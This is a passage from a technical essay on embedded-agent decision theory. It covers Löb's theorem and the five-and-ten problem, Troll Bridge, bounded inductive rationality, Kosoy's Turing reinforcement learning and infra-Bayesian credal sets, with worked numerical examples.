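This seems harmless, since it only shows what would follow from a proof of $P$. But a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 turns it into an actual proof. Write $\Box P$ for "$P$ has a proof". For a theory such as Peano arithmetic,

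$$\text{if the theory proves } \Box P \to P, \text{ then it proves } P$$

The proof of Löb's theorem uses Gödel's methods to construct a sentence $L$ equivalent to "if $L$ has a proof, then $P$". Suppose $L$ has a proof. Then "if $L$ has a proof, then $P$" has one too, and so does "$L$ has a proof", since checking a proof is mechanical. Together these give a proof of $P$, so $P$ is true by the theorem's premise. This shows that if $L$ has a proof, then $P$. That statement is equivalent to $L$, so $L$ has a proof, and $P$ follows.

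The agent can carry out steps 1 to 5 in its own logic, so it proves $P$ and takes the \$5. It has made no logical error. Its belief that taking the \$10 would yield nothing is true only because the agent acts on it, and further thought won't correct it.

This agent is biased because it takes the \$10 only by default. A less biased agent would search for any proofs about the two payoffs, shortest first, and would take the \$10 in this simple world. But if we replace the world with an equivalent program that is harder to predict, the genuine proofs get longer while the self-fulfilling proof stays almost the same length, so the agent may find the self-fulfilling proof first.

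People often reply that no real agent knows exactly what its hardware will do. That uncertainty makes the division possible, but it doesn't make the answer sensible. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The agent expects going right to end badly because it would then be insane. If this is its only reason for going left, its reasoning has gone wrong.

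### Beliefs about actions the agent never takes

An agent that hasn't computed its own choice can give every action a positive probability, so its expectations conditional on each action are at least defined. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) considered an agent that faces the five-and-ten problem every day and takes the bill with the higher conditional expectation according to a logical inductor, but this agent can still take the \$5 every day.

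Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. It bets that the payoff will be \$5 if the agent takes the \$5, and \$0 if the agent takes the \$10. Each bet lapses if its condition is false. The agent takes the \$5, so the trader's accurate bet pays out as expected and its absurd bet lapses. The trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day. Other traders can't profit from the absurd price, because their bets on what happens after taking the \$10 also lapse. The market therefore still meets the criterion that Garrabrant and colleagues proposed.

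Conditional estimates are unreliable even for actions the agent takes occasionally. *Musings on Exploration* (2018) points out that dividing by a small probability magnifies any error. If an action has a probability of 0.001 and the numerator in the formula above is off by 0.0005, the estimated payoff is off by 0.5. Kosoy's optimal estimators have the same weakness.

### Forcing the agent to explore

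The usual remedy is to make the agent try every action by choosing at random on a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of days that it can't predict. The trader with the absurd bet then loses money whenever the agent randomly takes the \$10. Garrabrant found that the agent learns to take the \$10 on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of days.

Agents that search for proofs have a similar remedy called the chicken rule: if the agent proves that it won't take some action, it takes that action immediately. Under this rule, a proof of $P$ would let the agent prove that it won't take the \$10, and the agent would then take the \$10. The self-fulfilling proof therefore fails at step 4.

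One problem with exploration is that some actions are traps. Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) notes that an agent that must explore would eventually press a button that destroys the world. An agent that presses the button with probability 0.001 each day has a 63% chance of doing so within 1,000 days.

An action may also have different consequences when the agent takes it at random than when it takes it deliberately. Garrabrant's example is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor rewards the agent for what it expects the agent to do. For instance, let the agent receive the bill it takes plus \$100 times the predictor's probability that the agent will take the \$5. The predictor knows only as much as the agent, so it can't tell when the agent will explore.

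If the agent nearly always takes the \$5, it earns about \$105 a day. On the rare days when it explores and takes the \$10, the predictor still predicts the \$5, and the agent earns about \$110. It concludes that the \$10 is better and switches. Once the predictor learns to predict the \$10, the agent's earnings fall to about \$10 a day. It never switches back, because taking the \$5 on a random day now earns only about \$5. For the same reason, such an agent learns to defect in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate it.

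### Troll Bridge

Demski's essay *Troll Bridge*, which presents results by Sam Eisenstat, describes a problem in which the chicken rule itself causes the agent to choose wrongly. The agent can cross a bridge for a payoff of 10 or stay put for 0. If it crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent receives −10.

In the probabilistic version, the agent is certain of everything its logic can prove. If it assigns probability 0 to crossing, it crosses, which is the chicken rule. If it assigns probability 0 to staying, it stays. Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher expected payoff and stays if the expected payoffs are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Let $Q$ be the statement "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10".

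1. Suppose that $Q$ has a proof, and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent is certain of $Q$, so crossing can't have had the higher expected payoff.
3. The agent must therefore have crossed because of the chicken rule.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
5. Therefore, if $Q$ has a proof, $Q$ is true.

By Löb's theorem, $Q$ has a proof, so the agent is certain that crossing would be a disaster and does not cross. But if its logic is consistent, the chicken rule never applies, and an agent that crossed because crossing looked better would have been safe. The agent would give up a payoff of 10 to avoid the explosion however small the penalty, even if it were only 0.000001.

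It is debatable how unreasonable this is. In another version, the agent acts only on proofs, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent's logic is inconsistent. One reader thought the agent was right to refuse to cross, since proving the bridge safe would amount to its logic proving its own consistency, which only an inconsistent logic can do. Demski conceded that the reasoning in that version isn't obviously pathological. The probabilistic agent is harder to defend, because it should be able to weigh a small chance that its logic is faulty against a likely gain.

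The chicken rule therefore blocks one kind of self-fulfilling proof but allows another. Garrabrant had also conjectured that proof length might distinguish the real consequences of a false supposition from the spurious ones. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a counterexample using an earlier form of the same problem, in which one action yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while the other yields 5.

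In 2021 Demski suggested giving the agent a second, "counterfactual" expectation for each action to guide its choices. This should agree with the conditional expectation in situations that really occur, because otherwise, Demski argues, a bookmaker could make a sure profit from the agent. But the two could differ under the supposition in step 1, where a proof of $Q$ would lower only the conditional expectation. The agent might then still cross for a good reason, so step 3 would fail. Demski had not yet constructed a rule that behaves this way.

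### Practice, and choices that come once

Most of these puzzles concern an agent that knows its own code and has no experience. In a 2019 exchange with Demski about whether agents need logic at all, Kosoy took the view that experience is what makes an expectation reasonable, and that we should study agents that face such problems repeatedly and learn.

Troll Bridge looks milder for an agent that learns only from its rewards. Suppose crossing pays 1, staying pays 0.5 and an explosion pays 0, as in *Musings on Exploration*. On 2% of days the agent explores by flipping a coin to decide whether to cross, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring. If the agent usually crosses, the bridge blows up on about 1% of its crossings, so crossing earns it about 0.99 on average and it keeps crossing. If it usually stays, it crosses only when exploring, gets 0 each time, and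 keeps staying. The result depends on which habit the agent starts with, which is unfortunate but not absurd.

Repetition doesn't protect an agent that also reasons logically. Demski reports, without giving the proof, that an exploring agent based on a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, then discover the argument from Löb's theorem and stop crossing.

The other difficulty is that an agent can't learn by trial and error about choices it faces only once, such as whether to press a button that destroys the world. In the discussion of Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), Garrabrant considered an agent that almost never explores but simulates worlds in which its random numbers made it explore, and learns from those. This works only if the environment doesn't also respond to what the agent does in the simulated worlds, and an environment that contains good predictors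 of the agent may well respond.

### Bounded inductive rationality

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops a general theory of repeated choices. In each round $t$, an agent sees a finite set of options, picks one and receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't define a reward for the options the agent didn't pick, so it needs no account of what would have happened if the agent had picked them.

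A hypothesis in this theory is a program that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward $h_t$. The agent also states an estimate $e_t$ of the reward it will get. Oesterheld and colleagues call it a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions. It must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run:

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\ \frac1T\sum_{t\le T}(e_t-r_t)\ \le\ 0$$

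And it may keep rejecting a hypothesis that promises more than its own estimate only if that hypothesis has a bad record. To establish this, the agent has to test the hypothesis by following its recommendation in some set of rounds $M$. If it rejects the hypothesis infinitely often, then over the rounds $T$ in which it does so,

$$\sum_{t\in M,\ t\le T}(r_t-h_t)\ \to\ -\infty$$

An auction produces such an agent. Every hypothesis has an account and bids the smaller of its balance and the reward it promises. The agent follows the highest bidder and adopts the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward, so hypotheses that promise too much lose money. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, such as $1/(n\,i^2)$ for the $i$th hypothesis in round $n$. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity, so even one with a poor record can eventually afford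 another test. But the total allowance per round shrinks to zero. The agent's estimates can exceed its rewards in total by no more than the allowances paid out so far, which come to about 24 after a million rounds.

If the hypotheses run within some time limit, the agent needs only slightly more time, by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. Except in trivial cases, the agent can't stay within the same limit. If it could, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different one and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test that hypothesis.

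### What the agent learns

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if in every round an efficient program can identify an option guaranteed to give a reward of at least $L_t$, then the agent's average reward is at least the average of $L_t$ in the limit. The reward from this option never falls below the $L_t$ promised by the hypothesis that recommends it, so the agent can reject that hypothesis only finitely often.

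This solves the repeated five-and-ten problem. If we count \$10 as a reward of 1, the hypothesis "take the \$10 and get 1" always predicts its reward correctly, so the agent takes the \$10 in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. Each hypothesis predicts the reward only for the option it recommends, so the agent can't reject the \$10 because of an absurd belief that it is worthless.

A similar theorem covers payoffs that depend on hard computations. Suppose one option pays the $2^t$th binary digit of π and the other pays a known amount $x_t$. As with logical induction, assume that the digits are unpredictable. A hypothesis that recommends the digit and promises 0.49 will beat its promise on average, provided the rounds in which the agent tests it are unrelated to the digits. The agent's estimate must therefore settle at 0.49 or above, and likewise for any other number below one half. Since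 the agent also can't overestimate, it has to earn at least the larger of $x_t$ and one half on average. It can do this only by choosing the digit when $x_t$ is below one half and the known amount when $x_t$ is above.

The theory also handles a choice that is contradictory for a logically omniscient agent. The first option gives a reward of ½. The second gives 1 if the agent's program picks the first option, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew what it was going to pick would always prefer the option it wasn't going to pick. The boundedly rational agent learns to take the first option, because the second gives 0 whenever the agent tries it.

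By the usual measure, this agent has a regret of ½ in every round, since the option it rejects would have paid 1. Regret can be sublinear here only if the agent can randomize in a way its environment can't predict. Oesterheld and colleagues don't want to require this, and they show that minimizing regret can be a bad goal. Suppose an agent picks option 1 with probability $p$. Option 1 pays $\tfrac14+\tfrac p2$, and option 2 always pays $\tfrac p4$ more. The expected regret is $p^2/4$, so an agent that minimizes it never picks option 1 and earns ¼, although it could earn ¾ by always picking option 1.

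For similar reasons, the theory gives the better result in Newcomb's problem if the predictor is reliable. The guarantee doesn't extend to Garrabrant's version, where the predictor can't foresee a test. An agent that usually takes the \$10 would test the \$5 on days when the predictor expected the \$10, so the test wouldn't yield the promised \$105.

The outcome in Troll Bridge also depends on what happens during tests. The auction has no chicken rule and no separate exploration step, because the agent tests a hypothesis by following the highest bidder. If the bridge holds during these tests, the hypothesis "cross and get 1" builds up a perfect record, and no argument from Löb's theorem can stop the agent from crossing. But if the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses without a history of safe crossings, the agent can never acquire that history.

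When two such agents play each other, the theory allows almost any outcome that gives each player more than it could secure alone. They can learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma but are not guaranteed to. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version of the criterion could provide the kind of coherence that logical inductors have.

All these guarantees hold only in the limit, and the wait can be very long. With the allowance above, the tenth hypothesis on the list receives a total of 0.5 only after more than $10^{21}$ rounds. Until then, even if it could deliver 1, it can't outbid a rival that reliably delivers 0.5. Another schedule of allowances could shorten the wait, but the criterion doesn't limit how long the wait can be.

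The theory is least suited to choices the agent faces only once. The agent considers only the reward in the current round, so it ignores any later harm from its action. It must also keep testing any hypothesis that predicts a higher reward than its own estimate, until that hypothesis has a bad enough record. If a hypothesis predicts a reward of 1 for pressing a button that destroys the world, and the agent's estimates stay below 1, the agent will eventually press it. It has to learn what the button does some other way, such as by running a program that simulates the result.

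## Turing reinforcement learning, 2019

In a 2019 exchange with Demski about whether agents need logic, Kosoy proposed a design for an agent that can simulate what a button does before pressing it. Such an agent has to decide which simulations are worth running.

### Practicing before acting

Demski argued by analogy with prediction. An agent ultimately cares about reward, and it could learn from reward alone by trying out strategies and keeping those that get more of it. Learning to predict observations is a different task, but it also helps. An agent can get much more feedback on its predictions, even while it only watches, and methods that predict well tend to be useful for choosing actions. Demski suggested that reasoning about computations could help in a similar way. An agent can make up mathematical puzzles, test its methods of reasoning on them and keep the methods that work, without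 new data from the world.

In chess, for example, someone can explain the rules in a few minutes, and after that a learner's progress depends mostly on how long it spends working through possible games. If an agent played well in its first real game, we would suspect that it had practiced on simulated ones. Demski also expected that practice on programs the agent can run would teach it to judge programs that take too long to run. The agent should find the relevant practice problems itself, because a designer who supplies them has already decided for the agent which problems are alike.

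Kosoy preferred to start from what an agent should achieve, since we can only speculate about how intelligent agents work inside. The usual requirement is a regret bound, a proved limit on the agent's regret. A regret bound refers only to reward, but prediction still has a clear role, because the algorithms Kosoy used to prove such bounds choose actions by sampling from the agent's beliefs about its environment. Kosoy knew of no similar result for logic, and doubted that having an agent prove theorems about programs it can't run to the end would lead to a practical method that could do more than a simpler one without logic.

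Demski did not claim that agents need formal proofs to find out what long programs do. He and Kosoy disagreed more deeply about what makes a standard of reasoning worth having. Demski valued logical induction because it describes what it means to do well at something people do, such as judging how likely an unproved statement is, even though the algorithm is far too slow to be how people do it. In a later exchange, Kosoy asked why an agent should care whether a trader could exploit its beliefs if its environment doesn't allow such trades. Demski agreed that this is a weakness, but he thought the approach was strongly supported by the many properties it implies that seem desirable for other reasons.

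They also discussed agents that can read each other's source code. Demski thought a single game between such agents is much like a repeated game, because each can work through what the other would do. Kosoy described a game that makes this comparison exact. Two players submit programs, and each program receives the other's code. Each program keeps a current answer while it runs, either "cooperate" or "defect". At every step the run ends with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and the current answers then become the moves in one round of a prisoner's dilemma. A program can start with "cooperate", simulate its opponent and copy the opponent's latest answer, much like tit-for-tat in a repeated game.

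For example, suppose that mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Suppose also that the copying program lags $k$ steps behind. If its opponent switches to "defect" for one step, the opponent gains 1 if the run ends at that step, but loses 2 if the run ends $k$ steps later. Defecting therefore doesn't pay if

$$2(1-\varepsilon)^k > 1$$

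With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $k = 10$, the left side is about 1.8, so two copying programs cooperate in equilibrium without having to prove anything about each other's code.

### A learner with a computer attached

A reinforcement learner is an agent that learns from rewards which actions to take. Kosoy's proposal connects one to a computer. As well as acting in the world, the agent can ask the computer to run any program for a limited time, and then observe the output. Kosoy named this Turing reinforcement learning, because the computer is in effect a universal Turing machine. (Kosoy later renamed these agents "metacognitive agents", since the term "reinforcement learning" suggests a world without traps.)

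The agent's prior covers the outputs of programs as well as events in the world. It includes the fact that the outputs are consistent, but not what they are. For instance, a program always gives the same output for the same input, and if it outputs 7, a second program that adds 1 to its output must give 8. A designer could build in more facts about how programs work, but Kosoy didn't think that any algorithm that was even weakly feasible could have a prior nearly as strong as the ability to prove theorems about programs in Peano arithmetic.

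Some of the agent's hypotheses connect programs to the world, such as "this lamp is on whenever program $P$ outputs 1 for the current hour". The agent can then run $P$ to predict whether the lamp is on, or watch the lamp for evidence about the output of $P$. Running programs can therefore change the agent's beliefs about the world without any new observations of it. Kosoy pointed out that someone who could see only these beliefs would think the agent had secret evidence, which here comes from mathematics. Demski would have preferred a more general theory that allows beliefs to change through thought without specifying where the evidence comes from.

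Kosoy saw better use of computing time as the main advantage of this design. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer allocates the time in advance, because each hypothesis is either in the prior or not. AIXI*tl*, for example, runs every program on its list at every turn. An ordinary learner with 1,000 hypotheses that each take one second to run needs 1,000 seconds per turn, even if only two matter for its next action. A Turing reinforcement learner can keep the other 998 as descriptions and run them only when their outputs would be useful. It can also hold a hypothesis whose predictions it has not yet worked out, as an embedded agent has to do in a large world.

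In logical induction, the agent learns from a fixed sequence of theorems and does not choose which programs to run. Kosoy's overview *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) argues that learning this way is bound to be astronomically inefficient, and that an agent should make that choice as it goes along.

Asking the computer to run a program is an action, so a hypothesis can include its consequences. In Soares's game Heating Up, the agent could learn that reversing the hash makes it too hot, if it does this on the attached computer. The learner also computes to update its beliefs and choose its next request, but the proposal leaves that computation out of the agent's model of the world.

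### Hypotheses about part of the world

An incomplete hypothesis describes some regularities of the environment and leaves the rest open. Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, had already shown that a forecaster can learn from such hypotheses. One example is a stream of bits in which every second bit repeats the one before it:

$$o_1 = o_0, \quad o_3 = o_2, \quad o_5 = o_4, \quad \ldots$$

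The bits $o_0, o_2, o_4, \ldots$ may come from coin tosses or from a process that no program could predict. A complete hypothesis would have to assign probabilities to these bits too. An incomplete hypothesis is instead a set of probability distributions over infinite sequences, and in this example it contains every distribution under which the pairs are certain to match. The uncertainty about which of these distributions is true is Knightian, meaning that the forecaster assigns no probabilities to them. The set is convex, because any mixture of two distributions in it is also in it. (A credal set is a convex set of this kind that is also closed.)

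Incomplete hypotheses can also describe noise. Suppose that each observation is 0, 1 or 2, and that 30% of the time a faulty sensor reports one of these values at random. Each value then has a probability of at least 10% at every step, whatever the sensor is measuring, and this fact alone is an incomplete hypothesis.

Kosoy proved that for any countable collection of incomplete hypotheses, there is a forecaster whose predictions converge to every hypothesis in the collection that is true. More exactly, let $F_n$ be its forecast after $n$ observations and $M_n$ the set of distributions that a true hypothesis $M$ still allows. (The theorem also covers cases where one can only specify a somewhat larger set.) Then, with probability 1,

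$$d_n(F_n, M_n) \to 0$$

where $d_n$ measures the distance from a forecast to the nearest distribution in the set. The choice of $d_n$ determines, roughly, how far into the future the forecasts must be reliable. The result holds even if an adversary who sees the forecasts chooses everything that the hypothesis leaves open.

The proof adapts the market from logical induction. The forecaster publishes a distribution over the whole future, and gamblers bet against it at odds that are fair under that distribution. Suppose $o_0$ is 1 and the forecaster gives only an 80% chance that $o_1$ will also be 1. A gambler can pay 80 cents for a ticket that pays \$1 if the bits match, for a certain gain of 20 cents. The forecaster chooses its distribution so that the gamblers as a group make no net profit. This limits what each of them can ever win, so the gap must shrink to zero. The same argument works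 for any incomplete hypothesis, because when a forecast lies outside the hypothesis's convex set, a plane separates the two and defines a bet that is profitable if the hypothesis is true.

Incomplete hypotheses partly address the problem of a learner that takes more computation to run than any of its hypotheses, because such a learner may still be able to represent a simple regularity of the world that contains it. Realizability then requires only that the environment satisfy at least one of the incomplete hypotheses. However, the 2017 theorem gives no convergence rate for the forecasts, and Kosoy did not analyze how much computation they would require.

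For an agent that acts, Kosoy thought it more natural to use incomplete hypotheses directly than to forecast. The agent judges each policy $\pi$ by the worst case that the hypothesis $M$ allows, and chooses the best:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\mu \in M}\ E_{\mu}^{\pi}[\text{reward}]$$

Suppose the agent earns 1 for every bit it predicts correctly. If it predicts that the second bit of each pair will match the first, it earns at least ½ per bit on average, however the first bits are generated. A regret bound for incomplete hypotheses compares the agent's reward with this kind of guarantee. Kosoy later coauthored *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, which studies models that associate each decision with a convex set of distributions.

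### A short slow program and a long fast one

Kosoy used an example with two programs to show how an agent could gain from reasoning before it observes. In a version with illustrative values, the world shows the agent a new number every second. The agent has one second to predict a bit that depends on the number, and it earns a reward of 1 if it is right.

- A program $P_1$ computes the bit correctly. It is only 20 bits long, but it takes 10 seconds.
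- A program $P_2$ gives the same outputs in 0.01 seconds, but it is 60 bits long.

Let $H_1$ and $H_2$ be the hypotheses that the world behaves like $P_1$ and $P_2$, respectively. Both are true, but a simplicity prior gives $H_1$ a weight of $2^{-20}$ and $H_2$ a weight of $2^{-60}$. The agent can record what it sees and check $P_1$ against the records later, so it can learn $H_1$ from a few observations. But $P_1$ is too slow to use, so the agent still has to guess each bit and earns about ½ per second.

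The agent can also consider the purely mathematical hypothesis $M$ that $P_1$ and $P_2$ always give the same output. It can test $M$ without observing the world: in its spare time, it picks inputs, runs both programs on them and compares the results. Each comparison takes about 10 seconds, so 500 take about 83 minutes. If the programs disagreed on 1% of inputs, the chance of 500 random comparisons all matching would be only 0.7%. Together, $H_1$ and $M$ guarantee the same reward as $H_2$, so the agent can use $P_2$ and earn nearly 1 per second, provided its test inputs resemble the numbers it observes in the world.

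Learning chess is similar. The rules define a short program that finds the best move by searching every continuation, but it is far too slow to use. A skilled player uses something more like a long, fast program that approximates the short one.

### How many observations this saves

In simple prediction problems like this one, an agent can learn $H_2$ directly without a very large number of observations, contrary to what Kosoy wrote. If each observation rules out half of the remaining programs, it takes about 20 observations to single out a 20-bit program and 60 to single out a 60-bit one. *An Incomplete Theory for RL* notes that the amount of data needed in standard learning guarantees grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, and therefore only linearly with their length in bits. The comparisons would save the agent about 40 observations, or 40 seconds of experience, but would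 take more than an hour of computing.

The saving can be much larger when the agent learns only whether it succeeded. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives the example of an agent that types a password one bit at a time, has to start again after any mistake, and receives a reward only for the complete password. A password of $n$ bits adds about $n$ bits to the description of the environment, but the agent needs on the order of $2^n$ attempts to find it, because each failure rules out only one possibility.

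We can combine this with Kosoy's example. Suppose that a lock shows a new number each time and opens only if the agent replies with the long string that $P_1$ computes from it. The lock usually waits one second for a reply, but sometimes a minute. When it waits a minute, the agent can try slow, short programs, and it needs about 520,000 attempts on average to find a 20-bit one. Finding $P_2$ the same way would take about $6 \times 10^{17}$ attempts, or 18 billion years at one per second. An agent that learned $P_1$ from the lock and "$P_1$ equals $P_2$" from its own computer would avoid nearly all of those attempts.

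This assumes that the agent has already thought of $P_2$. Running every 60-bit program once, for 0.01 seconds each, would take about 365 million years. The agent therefore needs a better way to find candidates, such as rewriting $P_1$ in ways that it knows will preserve the outputs, or gradually improving a fast program, as chess programs do when they train by playing themselves. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) makes the related argument that large trained models could in principle solve any task by brute force, without insight, so the key quantity to optimize is the time a solution takes.

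### Separate budgets for experience and thought

Kosoy suggested turning this example into a general requirement. Let $H$ be any hypothesis about the physical world and $M$ any purely mathematical one. If both are true, the agent should learn to exploit them together once it has enough physical samples for the complexity of $H$ and enough mathematical samples for the complexity of $M$. A physical sample is an observation of the world, and a mathematical sample is a result from the computer. If $\ell$ is the length of a hypothesis in bits, one way to write the condition is

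$$n_{\text{physical}} \ge f(\ell(H)) \quad\text{and}\quad n_{\text{mathematical}} \ge g(\ell(M))$$

for some functions $f$ and $g$. The length of $M$ does not appear in the first condition, so an agent with plenty of computing time would need no more experience to exploit a long mathematical fact than a short one.

Kosoy's 2019 comments do not prove a regret bound of this kind. They don't specify $f$, $g$, a suitable prior, or a rule for choosing which programs to run. The lock example shows that $f$ would have to grow exponentially unless one excludes such environments. Kosoy called the idea "half-baked" and expected regret bounds for incomplete hypotheses to lead to a proof, but had not worked out the details.

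It also isn't clear which hypotheses an efficient agent could learn. In a later discussion, Kosoy noted that feasible algorithms with regret bounds existed only for very limited classes of environments, such as those with few states. For some large classes, including all short programs that run within a fixed polynomial time limit, one can rule out such algorithms. Kosoy hoped to find an intermediate class small enough to learn efficiently but rich enough to be useful, and suspected that deep learning's success is a sign that one exists.

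In the same discussion, Demski asked whether such an agent could use any reasoner better than itself. Kosoy was fairly sure that it could, by running the other reasoner as a program and adopting the hypothesis that its answers are reliable. But if all the agent's hypotheses took this form, the agent would need too much data and computing time. Kosoy therefore suggested using such programs as components of hypotheses that also have some structure the agent can examine.

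### What a computation is worth

The idea of choosing computations for their benefits is much older than Kosoy's proposal. In 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of the value of computation, which treats each computation as an action with an expected benefit and a cost. In its simplest form, the value of running a program $c$ is

$$V(c) = E\Big[\max_a U(a \mid \text{result of } c)\Big] - \max_a U(a) - \text{cost}(c)$$

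where $U(a)$ is the expected utility of an action $a$.

For example, suppose an agent can take \$4 or accept a bet that pays \$10 if a certain program outputs 1 and nothing otherwise. If the agent assigns a 50% probability to the output 1, the bet is worth \$5 and the agent should accept it. If it runs the program first, it will get \$10 half the time and take the \$4 otherwise, for an average of \$7. That is \$2 more, so running the program is worthwhile if it costs less than \$2. If the probability is 99%, running the program is worth only 4 cents. And if the alternative to the bet is nothing rather than \$4, running the program is worthless even at 50%, because accepting the bet is never worse than refusing it.

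The value of a computation therefore differs from both the amount of uncertainty it removes and the difficulty of the problem. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) uses a one-step version of Russell and Wefald's theory to explain why a hard problem can justify either more work or giving up, depending on how much progress the agent expects.

Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, review recent research on resource-rational reasoning, which judges an agent by how well it balances the quality of its decisions against the cost of reaching them. One method they describe, by De Sabbata and colleagues, trains a language model to write out its reasoning only when this is useful. Roughly, if $p_0$ is the probability that the model gives to the right answer without the reasoning and $p_1$ the probability with it, reasoning of length $l$ earns

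$$\log p_1 - \log p_0 - \gamma\, l$$

where $\gamma$ is the cost per token, or word fragment. With $\gamma = 0.005$, 100 tokens that raise the probability from 20% to 80% earn about 0.9. On an easy question, where they raise it from 90% to 95%, they earn about −0.45. Oh and Gobet report that models trained in this way reason at greater length about harder problems.

These calculations require the agent to have sensible probabilities for the results of computations it hasn't run, which is the problem of logical uncertainty again. For a logically omniscient agent, the expected benefit would always be zero. Turing reinforcement learning would instead have the agent learn these probabilities from the programs it runs. Choosing programs would also be part of its policy, so a regret bound on its total reward would include any reward lost by choosing badly.

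The example with $P_1$ and $P_2$ also shows why the one-step formula isn't enough. A single comparison of the two programs doesn't change what the agent does next, so its one-step value is negative, although 500 comparisons may be very valuable. Oh and Gobet describe models of planning that account for this by including the later computations that each computation makes possible. Calculating these values exactly is usually impractical.

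The benefit of finding $P_2$ also lasts for as long as the agent keeps using it. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) contrasts this kind of computation, which makes new hypotheses available, with the more commonly studied kind, which improves the output of a fixed model. Suppose the agent could otherwise use its computer to earn 0.1 reward per second, so that making 500 comparisons means giving up about 500 in reward. Using $P_2$ afterwards earns it an extra ½ per second. If only ten minutes remain after the comparisons, the extra reward totals 300 and the agent should not have made them, but if a full day remains, it totals 43,200.

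## Finding computations in the physical world, 2020 to 2022

Turing reinforcement learning gives the agent a computer but leaves the agent outside the world it models. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy, 2021), joint work with Alexander Appel, removed this separation. Its hypotheses describe the physical world without reference to the agent's sensors or actions, and the agent finds itself by working out where its program is running. The theory builds on infra-Bayesianism, which Appel and Kosoy had introduced in 2020, writing as Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*.

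### Credal sets and worst-case choice

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of agents whose hypotheses may be incomplete. In its simplest version, each hypothesis is a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions. With two possible outcomes, a credal set is an interval of probabilities. Suppose an urn contains 100 balls, each red or black, and the agent knows only that at most 25 are red. Its credal set contains every probability of red from 0 to 25%, and the agent does not regard any of these as more likely than the others.

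As in Kosoy's earlier work on incomplete hypotheses, the agent judges each option by the worst expected result that the set allows. Suppose a ticket pays \$1 if the next ball is red.

| Option | Least favorable chance of red | Worst expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a ticket for 10 cents | 0% | −10 cents |
| Sell a ticket for 10 cents | 25% | −15 cents |
| Sell a ticket for 30 cents | 25% | +5 cents |
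| Do nothing | any | 0 |

The agent therefore refuses to trade at 10 cents but sells at 30. A Bayesian who settled on a probability of 12.5% would buy at 10 cents, and would lose money on average if the urn held fewer than 10 red balls.

Models like this are much older than infra-Bayesianism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes their long history. Kosoy and Appel's aim was to combine them with reinforcement learning, including regret bounds. Their agent does not assume the worst about everything, because it still has an ordinary prior over its hypotheses. If hypothesis $M_i$ has prior probability $\zeta(i)$, the agent chooses the policy $\pi$ that achieves

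$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_i \zeta(i)\,\min_{\mu\in M_i}E^{\pi}_{\mu}[\text{reward}]$$

The agent assumes the worst case only for what each hypothesis leaves open, so a hypothesis that puts a low upper limit on some danger can lower the agent's estimate of that danger.

The agent doesn't average over each credal set because that would restore an ordinary Bayesian prior and its main weakness, Kosoy told Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, a 2022 podcast interview. If the prior is wrong about one part of the world, the agent may also fail to learn about another part that it could have predicted.

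For example, suppose the even-numbered bits of a stream are 1 with probability 60%, and the odd-numbered bits are always 1. Hypothesis A is right about the even bits but treats the odd ones as fair coin tosses. Hypothesis B treats the even bits as fair coin tosses but gives each odd bit a 90% chance of being 1. Every odd bit multiplies the odds in favor of B by 1.8, while every even bit lowers them by about 2% on average. A Bayesian with these two hypotheses becomes almost certain of B and stops using A's correct prediction of the even bits. An incomplete hypothesis could describe the even bits correctly and leave the odd ones unspecified, so B would gain no advantage over it from the odd bits.

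### Why a learner smaller than its world needs them

An embedded agent can't run a complete model of a world that does more computing than it does, so it has to remain uncertain about some things. Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* calls this limit irreflexivity. It also applies to an agent that faces a good predictor. If the predictor can simulate the agent, the agent can't simulate the predictor.

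Gelb gives an example with two independent yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. A predictor called Omega chooses one of them to ask. The agent may bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. It gains \$1.10 if it is right and loses \$1 if it is wrong. A Bayesian called Bob assumes that his bet has no influence on the right answer, so he thinks he has an even chance and expects to gain 5 cents. But Omega knows both answers and both of Bob's bets, and asks a question that Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so his expected result is

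$$\tfrac14(1.10)-\tfrac34(1.00)=-0.475$$

Bob could avoid the loss by supposing that his bets affect the answers, but this would be an odd belief about cause and effect. The infra-Bayesian agent, Ingrid, has a credal set that covers every way Omega's choice might depend on the answers. Whatever bets she considers, some distribution in the set makes her lose 47.5 cents on average, so she declines to bet.

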